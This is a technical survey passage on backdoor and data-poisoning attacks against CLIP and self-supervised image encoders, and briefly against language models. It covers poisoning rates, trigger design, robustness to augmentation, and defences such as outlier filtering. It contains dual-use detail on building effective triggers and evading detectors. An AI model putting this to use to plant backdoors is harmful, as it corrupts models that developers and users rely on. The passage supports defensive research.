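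Huang and colleagues also found what may be a backdoor that no attacker planted. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which make up about 0.03% of the dataset. Using optimisation, they recovered a cake-like pattern that made their own model match 92.4% of ImageNet test images to that caption, and a publicly released model match 98.9%. A similar search for "great white shark" produced patterns that worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark search started from random values. Still, repeated ordinary web content seems able to produce something close to a backdoor.

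### Poisoning through the text

In all these experiments the trigger is in the image, but the loss treats images and texts alike, so a phrase can also serve as a trigger. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, tested this on image search, where a user types a query and the model ranks pictures by their similarity to it. They tried to make any query containing the trigger phrase return pictures of boats.

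The construction mirrors the image attack. The attacker pairs pictures of boats, the target, with captions that describe other things but include the trigger phrase. Because the captions have little else in common, the text encoder learns to map the phrase to boats. Yao and colleagues trained on 1 million pairs from CC3M for 10 epochs. For a trigger of one rare word, they used 100 poisoned pairs, made from 20 boat pictures with five captions each.

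Yao and colleagues first picked the poisoned captions at random. Adding the trigger word to ordinary captions then put a boat picture first in 72.1% of searches, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. The rate rose to 92.7% when they chose captions whose incidental details suited the attack and used a text generator to write more of them. For a trigger that was a polite whole sentence, these changes raised the rate from 64.4% to 98.7%. On 1 million pairs from YFCC, the improved attack reached 70.6% for the word and 79.1% for the sentence. The researchers attributed the lower rates to noisier captions.

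The attacks also worked better with more varied captions. The word trigger succeeded in 77.6% of searches when the generator produced repetitive captions and in 92.7% when it produced the most varied ones. In a targeted attack on 24 photographs, with 35 poisoned captions each, variety raised the number of successes from 18 to 23. For the image trigger, the same kind of patch put the target first in 79.3% of searches with ordinary captions and in 85.7% with the improved ones. So the poisoning rate alone does not determine success, even for a fixed trigger and training method.

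A text trigger works only if someone types it, so a rare word is useful mainly to the attacker. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses common words as triggers, so people who don't know about the attack could set off the backdoor with ordinary queries.

### Number or fraction

If an attack's success depends on the fraction of pairs that are poisoned, collecting more clean data makes it less effective. If success depends on the absolute number, the attacker needs no more poisoned pairs for a larger dataset, and the defender has more data to search for them.

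Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects the attack by shrinking the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score was almost the same whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed high up to 1 million pairs and fell at 2 and 3 million. They concluded that once the model has trained on poisoned pairs more than some threshold number of times, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

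The first half of that claim is well supported. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor score hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs and the poisoned fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. But the results do not show that the threshold is a fixed number of poisoned pairs, because a threshold fraction of around 0.005% would fit them equally well. The attack with 75 poisoned pairs still worked in a dataset of 1 million (0.0075%) but had weakened at 2 million (0.00375%), and the attack with 300 was never tested below 0.01%.

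Yao and colleagues kept the fraction of poisoned pairs fixed and enlarged the dataset, up to 1 million pairs. The attack's success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, which would not happen if only the fraction mattered. However, a larger dataset also means more training steps and a better model, so the rise may not be due to the larger number of poisoned pairs.

The number of epochs matters as well, because the model sees every poisoned pair again each time it goes through the data. In the experiments on CC3M,

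$$300\ \text{pairs}\times30\ \text{epochs}=9{,}000\ \text{presentations}$$

out of 90 million in total. Training took about 88,000 steps, and a batch of 1,024 contained a poisoned pair about once in every ten steps. With the same batch size and number of epochs, a dataset of 50,000 pairs also gives 9,000 presentations, but they fall within fewer than 1,500 steps, with about six poisoned pairs in each batch. "300 pairs" is therefore shorthand for 300 pairs that the model sees 30 times each.

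### From 3 million pairs to billions

In a dataset the size of CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion pairs, 300 poisoned pairs would be 0.0000023% of the data. If the developer goes through the data only once, the model is trained on 300 poisoned examples instead of 9,000. Matching the earlier exposure would take 9,000 different pairs, assuming that a new pair teaches the model as much as a repeated one, which nobody has tested here. At the fixed rate of 0.01%, the attacker would need 1.28 million pairs. The experiments on CC3M don't show which of these numbers is closest to the truth.

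The targeted poisoning of LAION-400M also doesn't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their fraction of the dataset. Each attack poisoned a larger fraction than three pairs in 3 million, and Carlini and colleagues did not report trying fewer images.

The best evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Poisoning 100 documents was not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models learn from fewer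 examples, so their size could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. To check this, Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the data for the two smallest model sizes and got similar results.

Unlike a language model's loss, CLIP's compares each pair with all the others in the batch, so the result may not transfer. Souly and colleagues also found two things that could matter for CLIP. Poison bunched into a few batches was less effective per document, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor, so the effect of poison seen early in a long run may fade. Even for language models, it remains unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their fraction of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites work that argues for a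 near-constant number and a recent scaling law that depends on the fraction.

Poisoning rates also don't carry over from pretraining to later stages. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of image trigger all failed when they were in 0.1% of the fine-tuning data for LLaVA-7B, an assistant that answers questions about pictures. A tenth of that rate was enough for a patch in CLIP pretraining.

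The CLIP experiments show that a simple patch can work when 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, on datasets of up to about 12 million pairs. They do not show that 0.01% is the minimum, and developers cannot conclude from them that a larger crawl will be safe because of its size. Nobody has shown that 300 poisoned pairs would be enough in a dataset of billions.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a backdoor test of CLIP trained from scratch on more data than that. Recent studies have used larger encoders, but they fine-tuned existing models. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), for example, backdoored ViT-L/14 with 1,500 poisoned pairs out of 500,000 (0.3%). Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) also used 0.3% in *BadCLIP++*, and some of their attacks assume control of the training. They reported that at low poisoning rates, updates from clean pairs dominate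 during fine-tuning and wear the backdoor away, which is a reason to doubt that only the number of poisoned pairs matters.

A more informative experiment could use Conceptual 12M instead of billions of pairs. Adding 300 poisoned pairs would make the poisoned fraction 0.0025%, the same as with 75 pairs in CC3M, where the backdoor was weak. If the backdoor were strong with 300 pairs, that would mean its strength depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than the fraction. By Huang and colleagues' figures, training one such model takes about 400 GPU-hours.

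## Why training on augmented images picks up a trigger

An attacker can use a poisoned caption to link the trigger to a target in words. Training on images alone uses no captions or labels, so the attacker can only choose which images carry the trigger.

If the trigger appears only on pictures of Rottweilers, an encoder can learn to treat it as one more feature of Rottweilers. It then places any picture with the trigger near pictures of Rottweilers, and a classifier built on the encoder labels the picture "Rottweiler".

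### How a patch comes to mean "Rottweiler"

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. They pasted a small coloured square at a random position on half the images of one target class, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained an encoder on the dataset without labels, then trained a linear probe on a small set of clean labelled images. Finally, they pasted the square on the validation images and counted how many from the other 99 classes the probe assigned to the target class.

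The proposed explanation is that both augmented views of a poisoned image contain the square, so learning to detect it lowers the loss. The square is also easy to learn because it always looks the same, while dogs differ in pose, colour and background. The encoder therefore learns to detect the square and, since it occurs only in images of Rottweilers, associates it with them.

Two control experiments support this account. In the first, Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2, a contrastive method related to SimCLR, with the square in only one of the two views. The probe then assigned 52 triggered images to the target class, compared with 461 in the normal attack and 23 for a clean encoder. In the second, they put the square on 5% of the images, chosen at random from all classes. This was ten times as many poisoned images as in the normal attack, but the square lowered the probe's accuracy by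 only about five percentage points. The researchers think the square never became strongly linked to any class.

The trigger can also make a model misclassify images into classes that resemble the target. In a run on the full ImageNet with Rottweilers as the target, the five most common wrong answers for triggered images were all dog breeds.

### The argument in symbols

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, derived the association from a simplified model. Let $x$ be an image of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the image with the trigger on it. Suppose the encoder's output for $x_*$ is a weighted mixture,

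$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. If a plus sign marks the second augmented view, the similarity of the two views is

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+)=(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right].$$

Training increases the left-hand side. On the right, the first two terms compare the image content with itself and the trigger with itself. The bracket compares the trigger with the content. The content always belongs to the target class, so raising this term pulls $f(r)$ towards that class. When the attacker later puts the trigger on a picture of a cat, the embedding includes a share $\alpha$ of $f(r)$, which moves it towards the embeddings of Rottweilers.

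The bracket's weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is largest at $\alpha=0.5$ and close to zero when the trigger is either very faint or so strong that it drowns out the content. So the model suggests that a trigger can be too strong. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean image of the target class:

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

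where $\epsilon$ is a small number that comes from their assumptions about how well training has worked. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.23 at $\alpha=0.3$, peaks at 0.55 near $\alpha=0.78$ and drops to 0.40 at $\alpha=0.9$. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, and real encoders mix features in this way only approximately. The case for an optimum strength therefore rests on experiments.

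### Methods that do not compare views

If matching two views causes the problem, methods without that step should be harder to backdoor. Saha and colleagues tested six methods with ten pairs of target class and trigger. The table gives the average number of triggered images, out of 4,950, that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class.

| Method | Training task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Wrongly assigned, clean encoder | Wrongly assigned, poisoned encoder |
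|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match two views, push others apart | 49.9% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Match two views | 60.0% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match views and near neighbours | 59.0% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | Put shuffled tiles in order | 19.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | Predict how far an image was rotated | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
| MAE | Rebuild hidden patches | 64.2% | 13 | 82 |

The averages hide large differences between targets. With BYOL, the trigger for "gas mask" captured 3,682 images and the one for "vacuum cleaner" only 289. Each target had its own trigger, so the difference could come from the target class or the trigger.

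The results fit the explanation, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Jigsaw and RotNet produce such poor encoders that they may have failed to learn the trigger, along with much else. The masked autoencoder (MAE) is a better test because its accuracy is high. But Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole MAE encoder on labelled images, instead of training only a linear probe, and this could have weakened a backdoor.

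*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer comparison, because the MoCo-v3 and MAE encoders it attacks share the same transformer architecture, ViT-B. Fine-tuning reduced the number of wrongly assigned images from 1,709 to 686 for MoCo-v3, while a fine-tuned MAE encoder had 98 wrongly assigned images. So fine-tuning probably accounts for only part of MAE's advantage. However, the MAE figure covers only four target classes, compared with ten for MoCo-v3, and all these results are for a patch trigger.

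DINO and its successors train one network to match another's output on different views of the same image. The mechanism described here gives reason to expect that these methods can pick up a trigger too, but success rates for MoCo or BYOL do not measure how readily they do so.

### Triggers and random crops

A patch is useful to the encoder only if it is visible in both views, and random cropping often removes it from one. Li and colleagues repeated the patch attack on CIFAR10 with 1% of the images poisoned. With SimCLR, the attack succeeded on 33.2% of triggered images when the patch was in random positions, but on only 10.5%, about chance for ten classes, when it was always in the lower right corner.

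A patch in a fixed corner worked in Carlini and Terzis's CLIP experiments. The image only had to match its caption, so the patch did not need to appear in a second augmented view of the image.

CorruptEncoder exploits cropping instead. It combines a reference object, a background image and the trigger in one picture, as described in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). One crop can then show the object and the other the trigger, and the loss falls if the encoder gives the two crops similar embeddings.

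This is compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that a trigger in only one view hardly works. In their test, both views came from a picture of the dog, so the encoder could usually match them by the dog and ignore the square. It can't do that if one crop contains the trigger but not the object.

### A pattern across the whole image

CTRL, which Li and colleagues introduced with their derivation, avoids the cropping problem by spreading the trigger over the whole image. It represents the image's colour information as a sum of regular waves, strengthens a few of the fine ones by a fixed amount, and converts the waves back into pixels. The resulting pattern is too faint to see, and almost any crop contains some of it because it repeats across the image.

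With 1% of the images poisoned, CTRL succeeded on 62% to 85% of triggered CIFAR10 images, depending on the training method, but on only 20% to 39% of triggered ImageNet-100 images. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of at least 99%, but reaching that on CIFAR10 took a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the poisoned training images.

### A trigger trained against the augmentations

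Sun and colleagues trained a generator, a network that makes a different small change to each image, rather than choosing a pattern by hand. The generator could change no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. They alternated between two steps. First, they trained a stand-in for the victim's encoder on poisoned images with the usual augmentations. Then they adjusted the generator so that this encoder placed triggered images closer to real images of the target class.

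The generator therefore had to find changes that still worked after augmentation and further training. When the victim used SimSiam, another method that matches views, leaving out the stand-in encoder's training on poisoned data cut the attack's success on CIFAR10 from 84.6% to 17.4%.

This design also reduces a problem that every fixed trigger has. Expanding the logarithm in the SimCLR loss gives two terms:

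$$\ell_{i,j}=-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau}+\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)}{\tau}\right).$$

The first term falls as the two views of an image become more similar (alignment). The second falls as each view becomes less similar to the rest of the batch, which spreads the images out (uniformity). In a batch of 512 with 1% poison, about five images carry the trigger. A fixed pattern makes those five similar to one another, so the second term pushes them apart, which works against the cluster the attacker wants.

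Sun and colleagues measured both effects on the poisoned images during training. Compared with a patch trigger or CTRL, their trigger left the two views of an image better aligned and the images less spread out. They suggest this is because their pattern varies from image to image, which weakens the second term's effect.

They also ran the three attacks under the same conditions, with 1% of the images poisoned. The ranges below cover SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. CIFAR100 has small images like those in CIFAR10, but in 100 classes.

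| Trigger | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in training | 10.0–10.4% | 0.9–1.1% | 1.0–1.1% |
| Patch | 12.9–20.8% | 10.2–41.6% | 6.2–13.9% |
| CTRL | 23.9–34.8% | 53.5–85.7% | 35.6–46.6% |
| Optimised | 84.6–94.8% | 86.2–92.1% | 96.5–99.8% |

The optimised trigger is clearly the strongest, but the success rates of the other two depend heavily on how the encoder was trained. For CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR10, Li and colleagues measured 85.3%, while Sun and colleagues measured 32.2%. Sun and colleagues attributed the difference to their better training, which gave a clean accuracy of 90% instead of 80%. But more accurate encoders are not always harder to attack. On ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues' encoders were also more accurate than those in the CTRL paper, yet CTRL with SimCLR succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 20.4% in the CTRL paper.

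### Augmentations that destroy a trigger

Blur removes fine detail, which is where CTRL hides its pattern. When Sun and colleagues added Gaussian blur to SimSiam's augmentations on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance level. The optimised trigger was unaffected, at 98.6% without blur and 99.1% with it, because they had included blur when training its generator.

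Random noise on the training images can also mask a faint pattern, but Li and colleagues found that only strong noise did so. CTRL's success rate stayed high with noise levels up to 16 on the 255-point scale. At a level of 25, it dropped to 16%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Converting an image to greyscale should remove CTRL's pattern, which is only in the colour information. The attack still worked with random greyscale conversion, presumably because many pairs of views kept their colour.

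Against patch triggers, Tejankar and colleagues used a different augmentation, i-CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image onto another and adjusts the loss for the mixture. With MoCo-v3 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, i-CutMix cut the attack's success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting a black rectangle or random noise instead had almost no effect on the attack.

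Their explanation is that fragments of real images force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of relying on one small region. If so, i-CutMix may work less well against a pattern that covers the whole picture, but they did not test this.

### Poisoned and clean images become entangled

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li and colleagues tested whether a backdoor learned through contrastive learning differs from one learned with labels. They poisoned 1% of the training images in three datasets and used a ResNet-18 encoder throughout. For the contrastive attacks, they added a frequency trigger like CTRL's to images of the target class. They trained the supervised models for only 20 epochs and the contrastive models for 500, so that both would have similar accuracy on clean images.

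| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | Three supervised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% | 31.5–99.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% | 83.7–99.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% | 84.2–98.4% |

The first difference was in the training loss. In supervised learning, it fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, in some cases to nearly zero within a few epochs, because a trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class. In contrastive learning, it fell at about the same pace on both, because the encoder has to learn a poisoned image's content as well as the trigger to tell it apart from other images.

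The second difference was that the contrastive encoder placed poisoned images close to clean images of the target class. A supervised model doesn't need this overlap, because it can give two separate clusters the same label. A contrastive encoder has no labels to join the clusters, so the attack works only if the embeddings themselves are close. The researchers call this overlap "entanglement".

To measure it, they collected equal numbers of images from every class and treated the poisoned images as an extra class. For each of $m$ further clean images of the target class, they found the $k$ nearest embeddings in this collection. The entanglement ratio for class $c$ is the average share of those neighbours that belong to $c$:

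$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_i(c)}{k},$$

where $n_i(c)$ is the number of neighbours of image $i$ from class $c$.

For CIFAR100, the collection has 101 groups, so each would score about 1% if neighbours were picked at random. With MoCo, the poisoned images scored around 31%, about the same as the clean images of the target class. In the supervised attacks, the poisoned images scored no higher than unrelated classes.

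The encoder's response to the trigger also develops across the same layers as its ordinary features. Li and colleagues cut off a SimCLR encoder at four successive depths and trained a classifier on each shortened version. Clean accuracy rose with depth from 64.5% to 83.1%, and attack success rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. So they could not have removed the backdoor by cutting out a single late layer and still kept the encoder's accuracy.

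Most of the detailed measurements used CIFAR10, but the loss curves and the entanglement looked similar on the other two datasets. They also looked similar with a patch trigger and with three other network architectures.

### Stronger triggers can fail

Li and colleagues confirmed that a trigger can be too strong, as the simplified model suggested. As they strengthened the frequency trigger, the success rate of contrastive attacks rose to about 100% and then fell sharply, and the entanglement ratio rose and fell in a similar way. The success rate of supervised attacks also reached about 100% but stayed there.

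Patches behaved the same way. The table gives success rates on CIFAR10, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels.

| Side of the square patch, in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

When a large patch dominates the image, the encoder can match the two views using the patch alone. The poisoned images still resemble one another to the encoder, but it learns little that links them to the target class. Success rates near zero, far below the 10% expected by chance, suggest that the classifier assigns triggered images to another class.

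Li and colleagues also estimated how much information about the original image remained in the embedding of its poisoned version. The amount fell steadily as the trigger grew stronger, and the attack worked best when some of that information remained.

The best trigger strength depends on the setting, though. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five patches on each poisoned image, covering roughly a quarter of it, the attack on MoCo-v3 became slightly stronger, and the number of wrongly assigned images rose from 1,709 to 1,997. Defenders therefore can't assume that conspicuous triggers are harmless. Five separate patches may have left more of the object visible than one large patch would.

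### Defences made for labelled data

Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the images whose loss drops fastest early in training and then trains the model to unlearn them. When Li and colleagues set aside 1% of CIFAR10 this way, they caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised case but only 2.4% in the contrastive case. Picking images at random would have caught 1%.

The loss gave some indication of which images were poisoned. Setting aside 5% of the images caught 39.6% of the contrastive poison, about eight times what chance would give. But setting aside 20% still missed more than a third of the poison and would also have removed a fifth of the clean data.

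Defences that look for a separate cluster of embeddings also did worse against contrastive backdoors than supervised ones. Activation clustering searches each class for a small, distinct group of images. Even when Li and colleagues supplied the labels it requires, the target class did not stand out. SCAn, which uses a statistical model to look for classes that mix two populations, detected 28% of the contrastive frequency triggers and 68% of the supervised ones when allowed to flag 2% of clean images. The gap was much smaller for patch triggers, with 77% of the contrastive and 86% of the supervised ones detected.

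Neural Cleanse searches a finished classifier for the smallest pattern that makes images from all other classes switch to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags a backdoor if one pattern is unusually small, which corresponds to a score above 2. With a patch trigger, the supervised model scored 4.57 and the contrastive one 1.09, so the method missed only the contrastive backdoor. With a frequency trigger, the scores were 1.47 and 0.72, so it missed both, and this failure has more to do with the trigger than with contrastive learning.

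Results for STRIP, which checks inputs while the model is in use, give even less reason to blame contrastive learning. STRIP overlays other images on the input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. With 1% false alarms, it detected 1.1% of contrastive frequency triggers and 0.8% of contrastive patches, but it also detected only 2.4% of supervised patches in a clean-label attack. When the attacker had used false labels, it detected 30.6% of supervised patches. Contrastive attacks of this kind resemble clean-label poisoning, which may explain much of STRIP's failure.

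Pruning gave mixed results. Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images eliminated the supervised backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but in the contrastive encoder it reduced both accuracy and attack success. Another method, which prunes channels using a bound computed only from the weights, cut the contrastive attack's success rate to 14.3% while keeping clean accuracy at 80.4%. Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger still succeeded 87.6% of the time after that kind of pruning.

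Li and colleagues found that triggered images form an unusually dense cluster, which distinguishes contrastive poison. Removing dense clusters and retraining on CIFAR10 cut the attack's success rate against SimCLR to 13.3%, close to chance, but also discarded 10.2% of the clean images. A stricter setting discarded only 0.4% of the clean images but missed a fifth of the poison, which left a success rate of 43.8%. This is a form of outlier detection that flags images for being too close together instead of too far apart.

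The difference in learning speed depends on the training stage, not on the encoder. When the researchers added poisoned images to the labelled fine-tuning data, the loss on those images again fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. Loss-based checks may therefore still help someone adapting an encoder with labelled data.

### How easy the attack is

Li and colleagues called CTRL "embarrassingly simple" and concluded that self-supervised and supervised learning are comparably vulnerable. Their results support this on small images but not on ImageNet-100, where the three contrastive attacks succeeded 42% to 48% of the time and every supervised attack succeeded at least 84% of the time. Sun and colleagues closed that gap, but they first had to train a generator and a stand-in encoder.

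All these attacks also need images of the target class, and often a large share of them. In a balanced dataset with 100 classes, 1% of the images is one entire class. Sun and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100 used 1,300 images of a nautilus, so practically every nautilus in the training data carried the trigger. An attacker on the open web could not add a trigger to nearly every image of dogs or cars, but this is more plausible for a rare subject, such as a new product whose images mostly come from one source.

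Tejankar and colleagues tested a similar case by adding 700 poisoned pictures of one category from Food101, a set of food photographs, to ImageNet-100 and training a BYOL encoder on the combined data. A food classifier built on this encoder assigned 3,127 of 5,000 triggered images from other categories to the poisoned category, compared with 28 for a classifier built on a clean encoder.

It is unclear how much poisoned data an attack on a larger dataset would require. Saha and colleagues found that their patch attack on MoCo v2 had almost no effect at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, about 65 images. They suggested that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset, despite the low rate. Their test on the full ImageNet only weakly supports this. They poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler images, 0.1% of the data, and the classifier labeled 1,013 triggered images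 as Rottweilers, about 2% of the validation set. On ImageNet-100, with half as many poisoned Rottweiler images, it had mislabeled 9% this way. Part of the drop must come from the many other dog breeds in the full dataset, because some triggered images were misclassified as those breeds instead. The two percentages therefore can't be used to determine how much the extra clean data weakened the backdoor.

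## Filtering the data and training so that poison matters less

A developer who suspects that her training data is poisoned can try to find and discard the poison before the final training run, or change the training so that the poison has less effect.

### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues built a filter for CLIP that needs no trusted data and no knowledge of the trigger. It works like this:

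1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the embeddings of all the images and captions in it.
3. Score each image by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the batch, relative to those neighbours' distances to their own nearest neighbours.
4. Repeat until every image has a score, then discard the pairs with the highest scores.
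5. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining pairs.

The trigger is such a strong signal that the first model places triggered images in a region of their own. A random batch rarely contains more than one or two of them, so a triggered image's nearest neighbours in the batch are mostly clean images that are far away from it.

The score is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF. Let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from a point $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of the point $q$. Then

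$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in\mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A score near 1 means $q$ is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is more isolated than they are. Huang and colleagues used $k=16$.

In a one-dimensional example of the calculation, five clean points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a poisoned point lies at 20, and $k=2$.

| Point | Two nearest neighbours | Distance to the second | Score |
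|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 4, 3 | 17 | 12.75 |

The poisoned point scores $(17/2+17/1)/2=12.75$. The harmless points at either end score 2, so a cut-off below 2 would discard them too.

### How well the filter finds poison

The usual measure for such a filter is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The table below gives SLOF's AUC on CC3M and its false alarm rate, the share of clean pairs it flags when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs.

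| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | False alarms, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | False alarms, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.9% |
| Same patch, clean-label | 97.10% | 11.2% | 71.48% | 79.1% |
| Photo filter | 99.61% | 0.27% | 97.71% | 12.8% |
| Slight warping | 99.85% | 0.30% | 96.59% | 22.1% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.7% |
| Periodic pattern | 99.69% | 0.04% | 97.33% | 13.0% |
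| Targeted poisoning, one photograph | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.7% |

With ResNet-50, the filter is close to perfect except on clean-label poison. The results for ViT-B/16 show that AUC can make a filter look better than it is. The AUC for the patch is 96.4%, but catching 95% of the poison would mean discarding almost a quarter of the clean data.

For most triggers in ViT-B/16, the plain distance to the 16th nearest neighbour worked better than SLOF. It cut the false-alarm rate from 22.9% to 6.2% for the patch and from 62.7% to 0.07% for the overlaid picture. It did not help with clean-label poison, where the false-alarm rate was 84%.

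Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. This makes sense because the filter depends on the first model having learned the trigger. The clean-label attack on ViT-B/16 succeeded on only 19% of triggered images, and a model that has barely learned a trigger is unlikely to separate triggered images from clean ones. The poison would then still be in the dataset when someone trained a different encoder on it.

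The results were somewhat worse on other data. With ResNet-50, the AUC for the patch was 99.5% on Conceptual 12M and 93.7% on RedCaps. For clean-label poison, it was about 89% on both.

Older detectors did worse or took longer. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags examples with an unusually low loss, had an AUC between 28% and 64% with ResNet-50 on CC3M. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output as the whole image. It did well on most triggers but scored 48.7% on clean-label poison, and it took 11.2 hours.

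The outlier filter took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, not counting the first training run, which took about 100 GPU-hours, or the retraining, which takes nearly as long. The method therefore roughly doubles the GPU time needed for training, which is manageable for 3 million pairs but a serious burden for billions.

### What the filter throws away

Removing the top 1% of pairs was enough to stop the patch attack, but the other triggers required removing 5% to 10%. After Huang and colleagues removed 10% and retrained, the success rate fell from 100% to 0% for the patch, from 95% to 0% for the clean-label attack, and from 78.7% to 9.6% for the photo filter. When they planted three triggers with three different targets, the success rate fell from 74.7% to 15%.

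Most of what the filter discards is harmless. If an attacker has poisoned 0.01% of 3 million pairs, there are 300 poisoned pairs to find. Removing 1% of the data discards 30,000 pairs, so the precision, the share of discarded pairs that are poisoned, is at most

$$\frac{300}{30{,}000}=1\%.$$

When the filter discards 10% of the pairs, its precision is at most 0.1%. Even with the cut-off that catches 95% of the patch poison, it would discard 285 poisoned pairs and about 7,500 clean ones, a precision of 3.7%. The defender doesn't know which pairs are poisoned, so she can't find that cut-off. A high score is therefore very weak evidence against any particular pair or the website it came from.

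Low precision does little harm if the discarded pairs add little to training. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% of the data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most about one percentage point. The average accuracy of linear probes on seven datasets changed by less than a point for six of eight attacks, but fell by 1.1 and 3.1 points for the two attacks with several triggers. These averages could hide a loss on rare subjects, whose pictures have few similar neighbours and may look like outliers.

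The number of poisoned pairs a filter misses matters more than the share it catches. The photo filter attack poisoned 0.1% of 2.3 million pairs, or 2,300. A filter that missed 5% of them would leave 115, and Carlini and Terzis saw traces of a backdoor with only 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M.

### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues also ran the filter on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the top-ranked images by hand. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Others were the 798 near-identical images of birthday cakes.

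Images with hundreds of near-copies probably counted as isolated because the filter compared each image only with others in a random batch. Cake pictures make up about 0.03% of the data, so each one shares its batch of 2,048 with fewer than one other on average, and its 16 nearest neighbours are nearly all pictures of something else. If the filter had compared each cake picture with the whole dataset at once, it would have found 797 close neighbours and probably given the picture a low score. Huang and colleagues used batches to save time, but the batches also seem to be part of why the filter works.

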